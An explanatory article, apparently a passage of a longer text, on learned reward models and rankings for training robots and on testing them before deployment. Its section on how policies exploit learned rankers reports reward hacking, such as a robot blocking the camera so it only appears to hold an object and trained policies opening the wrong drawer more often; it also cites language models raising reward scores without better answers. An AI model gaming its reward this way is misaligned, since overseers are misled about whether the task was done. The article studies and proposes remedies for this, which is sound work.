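The robot can't affect U(s₀), so it does best by maximising the part in brackets, which is what it would receive if the engineer used U as the reward at every step. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that this teaches a robot to settle in a safe, fairly good state instead of risking the last step of the task.

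Suppose the towel is at H, and one more fold reaches N 60% of the time but otherwise drops the towel on the floor with no time left. If the reward is the change in U, attempting the fold has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.12, so the robot stops at H. With the task reward plus the potential, attempting the fold has an expected return 0.6 higher than stopping, so the robot attempts it.

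Whether stopping is a mistake depends on what the numbers mean. If 0.6 and 0.8 are the owner's cardinal utilities, the robot should stop. But Tan and colleagues' tasks included fitting parts together, and a part three-quarters of the way in is worth little. Without the potential form, average success on three of their real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robots reached good-enough states and stayed there. Other researchers still use the plain change. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026), for example, rewards each action by the increase in estimated progress that follows it.

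### From ranked states to ranked video frames

*Potential based reward shaping using learning to rank* (2017) presents an early method for learning from people's rankings of states. A user gives several partial and complete rankings of a robot's states. A learning-to-rank algorithm uses them to fit a model that ranks every state, and a mapping function turns the ranks into a potential for reward shaping. In one simulated task, a learner with this potential clearly outperformed a standard learner without it.

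Completing the partial order means guessing the position of S (stuffed in the drawer). If the completed ranking serves only as a potential, it can't change which policy is best, so a bad guess about S only slows training. But the engineer still has to decide whether a stuffed towel earns the task reward, which requires the comparison the owner never made.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, did without human rankings by treating later video frames as better than earlier ones. They fitted U to pairs of frames with the Bradley–Terry formula, set it to 0 for the opening frame, and calculated the probability that a state is ahead of the start:

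p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U(s)))

The robot could use log p(s) as its reward at every step, but U was trained only on states from successful videos. In other states U can take almost any value, and a robot that searches for high scores will tend to find states where U is wrongly high. Yang and colleagues illustrated this in a maze with two walls and 20 demonstrations. U was high in areas that no demonstration had entered, and moving greedily toward higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal.

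They therefore trained a classifier to tell states in the demonstrations from states in the robot's own attempts. If D(s) is the classifier's probability that a state came from a demonstration, then D(s)/(1 − D(s)) estimates how much more common that state is in the demonstrations than in the attempts. The full reward is

log p(s) + α · log[D(s) / (1 − D(s))],

where α controls how closely the robot must keep to the demonstrated states. With α = 1, a strange state with p = 0.95 and D = 0.1 earns −2.25, while an ordinary half-finished one with p = 0.6 and D = 0.5 earns −0.51. The classifier keeps training alongside the robot, so a loophole loses its high reward as the robot starts to use it.

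Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward on six real robot-arm tasks with GAIL, an older imitation method whose reward comes from a similar classifier without the ranking. Both methods learned to reach a point to within half a centimetre. GAIL failed to learn to draw, open a drawer, or push an object past an obstacle, and when sweeping it left 60% of the objects on the table. Rank2Reward learned all six tasks, each in under two hours, and swept every object off the table. The ranking helps because it rewards progress through the task, while the classifier only keeps the robot near what people did.

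The method needs a separate reward for each task, and changes in the background can cause classifier errors. Keeping the robot near the demonstrations also discourages it from reaching states they don't include, even when those states are part of a better way to fold.

### Vision-language judgements as a potential

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, replaced the videos with a vision-language model. As the robot explores, this model judges pairs of images from the robot's own attempts, with the option of stating no preference. Their program fits U to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula and uses the potential

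0.9 / (1 + exp(−U(s))),

or zero if the job has ended. The limit of 0.9 matters because the task reward is 1. When reaching the goal ends the job, the last step earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, whatever the state before it. With a larger potential, the last step could be a loss, which would discourage the robot from finishing.

The vision-language models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and they made many mistakes. Müller and Kudenko tested them on 10,000 ordered pairs of images for each of seven simulated tasks. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the models judged four of the tasks, and on each it picked the second image at least 80% of the time. The program presents pairs in random order, so this bias mostly produces contradictory answers that cancel out, which flattens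 the potential without reversing it.

They compared the potential with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses such a fitted score directly as the reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F's score. Using the score directly helped about as much as the potential in learning to open a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. This happened on the burner task even though 70.2% of the vision-language model's answers were correct, so a clear majority of correct answers doesn't make a score safe to use as a reward.

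The potential sped up learning in all five of those tasks. On button pressing, it beat a hand-designed dense reward that used the objects' exact positions. On the other two tasks, where the answers were no better than chance, it helped only slightly. Each result comes from five training runs in simulation. Learning was slower and less reliable in the more realistic kitchen scenes.

### What survives a wrong potential

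The invariance theorem holds for any potential, even an inaccurate one. Müller and Kudenko note that it also holds if the potential changes during training, so the engineer can keep refitting U without changing which policies are optimal. A bad potential can still slow learning, and because a robot can make only a limited number of attempts, it may end training with a bad policy.

Müller and Kudenko tested this by replacing the vision-language model with a program that answered correctly a chosen share of the time. They ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Learning clearly sped up when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, the potential steered the robot away from the goal, and early in training the robot did worse than with the sparse reward alone.

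But even with every answer wrong, the robot eventually learned to open the door, and overall it did better than with the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential makes a robot explore more. The sparse reward was also easy to beat, since many runs with it never reached the goal. On a job where exploring does damage, such as wearing out the cloth, a reversed potential might do much more harm.

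### General reward models for robots

Researchers have also trained models that score videos of many robots and tasks, given a written description of the task. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tune vision-language models to answer questions about progress, success or preference. An engineer can try one of these models on a new task without first collecting comparisons for it.

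*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) trained models to score a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it didn't fulfil or by cutting the video short. Without these failures in the training data, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

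Their larger model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67 points, on 2,831 attempts whose scores people had checked. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69. The comparison used general models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Errors also varied widely, and the best model was off by 1.39 points on videos of one two-armed robot.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to estimate progress frame by frame and to choose the better of two videos. They included comparisons because a failed attempt has no obvious progress score (a robot may fold half a towel and then drop it) but is clearly worse than a successful attempt at the same task. They used over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and played parts of successful videos backward to show the model what undoing progress looks like.

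On videos from places the model had never seen, adding comparisons to the progress scores raised Kendall's τ between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking from 0.31 to 0.54. Adding failed attempts raised it further to 0.64. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model could detect failures in 100 real attempts at seven tasks. Its F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, averaged 0.81 and was lowest for towel folding, at 0.58. The model relies only on visual input, so it can't detect a weak grip until the cloth slips. *Event2Reward* (2026) tries to learn more from failed attempts by using the stalls, setbacks and recoveries within them.

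Tan and colleagues' model compares views from before and after, and estimates how much of the remaining task the robot has completed or how much of its progress it has undone. It uses several cameras, including one on the wrist, and adapts to each new task from one demonstration. When sorting 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding t-shirts and clearing a desk by how well they had succeeded, the model was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% with only one camera.

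The table shows how real robots performed after training with each model's rewards.

| Source of the results | Task | Success before | Success after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | move a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | 75% with rewards from a person |
| Lee and colleagues | open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with rewards from a person |
| Liang and colleagues | one-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
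| Liang and colleagues | two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |
| Tan and colleagues | average of eight tasks | near 0% | 95% | 68% with a sparse reward |

The robots and tasks differ, so the rows don't show which model is best. Lee et al. and Liang et al. measured each success rate over 20 attempts, so the margin of error is wide. The comparison with rewards from a person is the most informative because it keeps everything else the same, and so shows how much the model's mistakes lower the success rate.

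In simulation, Tan and colleagues' potential hardly changed the final success rate, 81.0% compared with 79.9% for a sparse reward. But the robots needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way to their final success rate. Given the theorem, we would expect this from a potential that is mostly right.

### How a policy exploits a learned ranker

Training pushes a robot toward whatever the ranker scores highly, including states it scores highly by mistake. The robot can also raise its score without doing the job by changing what the camera sees. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Using several cameras makes this harder, but they would still miss a crease on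 the underside of a towel.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model. The model often signaled success too early. The robot's reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a failure that is harder to notice. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. Before training, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

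| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Failures with the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone would have shown an improvement, and the reward model would also have done well on the usual test. On attempts by the untrained robot, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

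Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The order was right, yet the wrong-drawer failures still increased. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of training that penalises moving too far from the original policy. In this model, the best policy produces each outcome with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / β),

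where a smaller β means stronger training. With weak training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it competes with. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

Suppose a robot is meant to fold the blue towel. It folds the blue towel in 10% of attempts, which score 0.65, and the red towel in another 10%, which score 0.60. The other 80% achieve nothing and score 0.25. With β = 0.5, the formula raises the blue towel's share of attempts to 18% and the red towel's to 16%, because both replace attempts that achieve nothing. With much stronger training, blue-towel folds would make up most attempts, since they score highest. But if a few red-towel attempts had the highest scores of all, strong training would favour those instead, and the success rate could fall.

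Before training robots to stack a red cube, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that Robometer's reward would make the robots stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

The drawer problem also carried over to a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer's reward did so in 24.2%, and policies trained on true completion in 10.0%.

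### Remedies

Training less aggressively only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues also tried withholding the reward whenever the robot moved an object not named in the instruction. This failed on the drawer task because the robot often nudges the other drawers even when it succeeds.

Changing the images before scoring them worked as a remedy. After each simulated attempt, their program put every object that the instruction hadn't named back where it started, rendered the scene again and gave Robometer the new images. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if it had achieved nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer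 in 10.8% of attempts. The method needs a simulator that can put the objects back, but no labels.

For unfamiliar states, Tan and colleagues offer an optional check. Their model estimates progress once by looking forward from the start and once by looking back from the goal. In familiar states the two estimates usually agree, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to diverge. The program gives each update to the progress estimate a weight of

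exp(−α · (difference / average)²),

where α sets how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.62 and 0.58 get a weight of nearly 1, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 get 0.37. The check can't catch a mistake that affects both estimates equally, as a convincingly squashed towel might.

A potential would cancel the extra reward for opening the wrong drawer only if the task reward is right. Tan and colleagues give the task reward when their own model estimates that progress has reached 95%, so a model error can affect both the potential and the task reward. The theorem guarantees only that the potential won't change which policy is best under that task reward, which may itself be wrong. Robometer's published training method also uses its own model to detect success. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Robometer's detector classified 89% of wrong-drawer failures as successes, but only 73% of real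 successes.

In a home, the owner could provide the task reward by inspecting the towel after each attempt, while the learned ranking serves only as a potential. Tan and colleagues' robots needed about 150 attempts per task. At five seconds per inspection, that would take the owner less than 15 minutes.

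## Testing a learned ranking before a robot acts on it

An owner can inspect every towel while a robot is training, but not once it works alone, so the ranking has to be right by then. She can check a ranking of five towel states by reading it, but nobody can read a utility function fitted to thousands of photographs.

The engineer can run six tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The first three need only photographs and the owner's answers, the next two also need a planner, and the last needs the robot.

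### Agreement on held-out comparisons

Before fitting the ranking, the engineer sets aside some of the owner's answers, then counts how many the fitted ranking reproduces. Suppose it agrees with 180 of 200, or 90%. If the answers are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take 800 answers.

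Pairs that share photographs aren't independent. Twenty-one photographs form 210 pairs, so one misjudged photograph can cause 20 errors. *Event2Reward* tested a model that picks the better of two robot videos on 433 pairs. These came from only 139 attempts, so the researchers resampled the attempts instead of the pairs. Average accuracy over ten tasks was 95.0%, with a 95% range from 89.9% to 99.0%.

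The engineer should also ask the owner some questions twice. If she gives her true preference 90% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will give the same answer both times 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Even a perfect ranking would then agree with only 90% of her answers.

Kendall's τ can also measure this agreement. Without ties, τ is (A − D)/(A + D), where A is the number of pairs that the owner and the ranking put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Agreement on 90% of pairs therefore gives a τ of 0.8.

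Ties need more care. The simplest version, τ-a, divides A − D by the number of all pairs, including tied ones. Liang and colleagues used it for Robometer. Another version, τ-b, is

(A − D) / √((A + D + X)(A + D + Y)),

where X counts pairs that only the owner ties and Y counts pairs that only the ranking ties. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) counts one-sided ties in this way when comparing predicted and real rankings of robot policies.

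Suppose the owner ranks C (crumpled), F (flat), H (folded in half) and N (folded neatly) as before, and considers T (folded in thirds) exactly as good as H. A ranking that reproduces this order, including the tie, gets a τ-a of only 0.9 but a τ-b of 1. A ranking that differs only by putting T slightly above H gets a τ-b of 0.95.

The calculation of Kendall's τ should exclude pairs the owner never compared. The ranking C, S, F, H, N, where S is the towel stuffed in the drawer, agrees with the owner on all seven pairs she ordered, so its τ is 1. Recording the other three pairs as ties would lower τ-b to 0.84, even though the ranking contradicts none of her preferences.

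*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) computes plain accuracy with half credit when a model ties two items that a person ranked. A model that scores every towel the same then gets 50%, as it would by guessing.

A reward model with a good average can still do poorly on harder jobs. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with people's scores for real attempts, leaving out pairs that people had scored equally. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools. One of the three was Tan and colleagues' model, which had sorted 92.8% of attempts correctly in its developers' own test. The two tests differ in method as well as tasks, since Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over a whole attempt. Still, the accuracy a developer reports may not hold in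 another home.

A model's agreement with people also depends on how the question is asked. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the best small model's judgements had a rank correlation with people's of 0.42 when it scored attempts one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. An engineer who plans to use single scores should therefore test the model on single scores rather than on pairs.

Some researchers instead check whether a model's scores rise during successful videos, which needs no human judgements. Tian and colleagues object that this check does not measure how the robot does the job. A robot can make steady progress with one object while knocking over a bowl.

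### Settled pairs and filled-in pairs

The engineer should next split the held-out pairs by whether the answers used for fitting already imply their order. Suppose they imply the order of 140 of the 200 pairs, and the ranking gets 136 of those right, or 97%. It gets only 44 of the other 60 right, or 73%. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but the margin of error on the 60 pairs is about 11 points, so the true accuracy on pairs of that kind could be as low as 62%.

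If a completed order fails on implied pairs, the software has a bug or the owner has changed her mind or made a mistake. Passing is weak evidence that the order is right, because all four completions of the towel order pass, including the one that would make the robot put every towel in the drawer. The guarantee that Brown and colleagues prove for a sufficiently low loss has the same limit, because it covers only pairs that the feedback ranks.

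A score near 50% on the filled-in pairs means that the method does no better than chance, and the robot should treat those comparisons as undecided. If the owner can't compare two states, neither order is correct, so the engineer should count such pairs separately instead of marking them right or wrong.

### Redescribing the states

Adding finer states can change a completed ranking even when the owner's preferences stay the same, as adding the partly folded state G did. To check for this, the engineer duplicates a state or adds an intermediate one, completes the order again, and checks whether the ranking of the original five states has changed. If a comparison changes, as the one between H and S did, it came from the choice of states, and the robot shouldn't rely on it.

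The engineer can test a utility fitted to images by photographing the same towels from another angle or in evening light. Suppose N scores 0.8 from above and 0.5 from the side, while H scores 0.6 from both. N has the higher average, but a robot with only a side camera would stop at H. The engineer should compare averages and also count how often the ranking reverses between photographs. Some reversals are legitimate, because the new angle may show a crease that the first one hid. The owner therefore needs to look at the photographs too.

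If a model compares two images or videos at a time, the engineer should test each pair in the reverse order too. In the *Event2Reward* test, swapping the order changed overall accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.6%. But across both orders, the model was right 99.3% of the time when the successful attempt came second and only 92.6% when it came first.

### Judging the states the planner chooses

A planner looks for high scores, so it tends to pick states that the ranking overrates. Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 states, and the ranking is perfect except that it puts ten of the worst at the top. The planner would choose one of those ten every time, but a test on 200 random pairs would still show about 98% agreement, because only about 2% of random pairs include one of them.

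Small errors cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors average zero over all states, but if the planner picks the highest-scoring of 100 states, that state's score will be about 0.56 too high on average.

The engineer should run the planner from many starting states without moving the robot, and collect the final states it chooses. The owner then compares each chosen state with another the robot could have reached, without knowing which one the planner chose. If the chosen states exist only as predictions, someone can arrange a real towel to match them. The ranking would clearly fail if it agreed with the owner on 90% of random pairs but only 60% of these pairs.

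In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of test pairs matters. They fitted reward models for training a language model, using a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judges. One reward model learned only from answers in an existing dataset, and another only from answers by the language model it would later train.

| Source of the fitting pairs | Accuracy on the existing dataset | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
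|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The language model's own answers | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first model would have scored higher on the usual test, even though it was worse on the answers it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern trained the language model poorly and tended to raise its score without improving its answers.

Failures found this way can improve the next ranking. Tian and colleagues gave a general vision-language model examples of robot failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions hardly helped, but adding images of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding step-by-step scores for the failures improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. After refitting the ranking, the engineer has to collect new choices from the planner, because the planner may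 have found different overrated states.

### Planning with several rankings

A ranking can pass these tests even if the robot's choice still depends on an assumption the engineer made. To check for this, the engineer runs the planner once with each plausible ranking. If a towel starts on the floor and the robot can reach all five states, three of the four plausible rankings lead to a neat fold and one leads to the drawer. The engineer should therefore ask the owner next whether she prefers S or N.

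Asking the owner to compare S and N settles the plan whatever she answers. If she prefers S, one completion remains, and if she prefers N, the three that remain all put N at the top, so the robot can ignore their differences. Asking about S and H would split the four completions most evenly, but it could leave the plan unsettled. If she prefers S to H, two completions remain, and the robot would fold the towel under one and stuff it in the drawer under the other.

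The question the robot should ask depends on what it can do. If it can make only one fold, two completions favour H and two favour S, so it should ask about H and S. If it can't fold at all, it should ask about S and F. Bıyık has robots choose questions for the information they are expected to give about a person's preferences, but here the engineer wants only information that could change the plan.

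When there are too many completions to list, a random sample is enough. For noisy answers, the engineer can refit the utility on resampled answers and with different penalties. The three fits to 40 towel answers in the earlier example ranked the settled states identically, but two put N at the top and one put S there. That disagreement also leads the engineer to ask about S and N. If folds can fail or actions have costs, the engineer has to vary the gaps between utilities as well as the order.

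Fits can agree and still be wrong. If they all use photographs that can't show whether a towel is damp, they may all rank a neatly folded wet towel highest.

### Comparing executed plans with a simple alternative

Finally, the robot should carry out plans based on the learned ranking and plans based on a hand-written goal or reward, such as "fold the towel neatly, or leave it flat if that fails". Both versions need the same towels, starting states and motor control. The owner then compares the results in pairs without knowing which version produced which result. Suppose she prefers the learned ranking's result in 15 of 20 pairs. If she were equally likely to choose either version, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

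If the owner has no preference between the results of the learned ranking and the hand-written goal, the hand-written goal is the better choice because it takes less work and is easier to inspect. If the learned ranking does worse, the engineer can replace its scores for the reachable states with the owner's order and run the planner again. If that fixes the plan, the ranking caused the problem. Otherwise, the cause is the action model or the robot's movements.

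Learned scores can do worse than a reward given only for success. *Event2Reward* compared several reward models with this success-only reward on four groups of ten simulated tasks. Adding scores from Robometer, one of those models, raised average success from 26.8% to 40.9% on one group but lowered it from 66.4% to 56.4% on another. The paper's own model beat the success-only reward on all four groups. On three real insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, robots trained for 30 minutes succeeded 23.3% of the time with the success-only reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 60.0% with the paper's model.

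### Accuracy and the resulting behaviour

The later tests would matter less if a more accurate ranking reliably produced better behaviour, as it did in one robot experiment. Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score simulated attempts from 1 to 5 and saved it at several stages of training. They used rewards from each saved version to train robots on three tasks. Versions with smaller errors on held-out attempts produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. But the versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, so they probably differed more than two finished models would.

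*Event2Reward* provides a counterexample. The researchers continued training one reward model in four ways and used each result to train simulated robots on four tasks, with five runs per task. The four ways used different combinations of three kinds of label:

- time labels, which treat later frames of successful attempts as further along
- preferences, which mark a successful attempt as better than a failed one
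- event labels, which mark, for example, the moment after a robot drops a cup as worse than the moment before

The table shows how often each model lowered its score after a lasting setback, how much its scores varied within an attempt, and how often the robots succeeded, averaged over their training.

| Labels | Score fell after a setback | Range of scores | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 41.6% | 0.593 | 19.6% |
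| Time and preferences | 48.6% | 0.568 | 19.4% |
| Events only | 58.9% | 0.002 | 8.3% |
| Time and events | 54.5% | 0.510 | 36.7% |

The model trained with preferences chose the better attempt 95.0% of the time, but it trained robots no better than time labels alone did. The accuracy test used the model's output for comparing attempts, while the robots' rewards came from a separate output for estimating progress. An engineer should therefore test the output that will supply the robot's rewards.

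The model trained only on events was the best at ordering setbacks, but robots trained with it did worst because its scores were too close together to give them much guidance. A planner that ignores costs and picks the highest-scoring state could still have used those scores.

Razin and colleagues isolated this effect in language models. They took a perfectly accurate reward model and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. Training with it improved the language model's answers much more slowly than training with several less accurate reward models. Across six reward models, the true improvement after one pass through the training data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't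 mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six models and one had been built to separate accuracy from variance. With longer training, improvement under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

Accuracy matters more when a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N). Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examined 113 reward models and found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted best-of-N results. Training results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual people's preferences, reports that it predicts both best-of-N and training results better than other benchmarks do. A planner that compares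 all the states it can reach and picks the best is closer to best-of-N than to training.

An error's effect also depends on which state it concerns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors help in a simplified kind of training. A policy that often produces a mediocre result and seldom the best one can get stuck on the mediocre result, and scoring that result too low can prevent this. A robot that usually stops at a half-fold might learn the neat fold sooner if the ranking scored the half-fold too low. Shang and colleagues then adjusted accuracy to account for how harmful each error is. The adjusted measures usually predicted language models' performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

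They also prove that, for a limited time, a wrong score for a result the initial policy almost never produces has little effect on training. A planner doesn't have this protection, because a full search will find a rare state if it is reachable and has the highest score.
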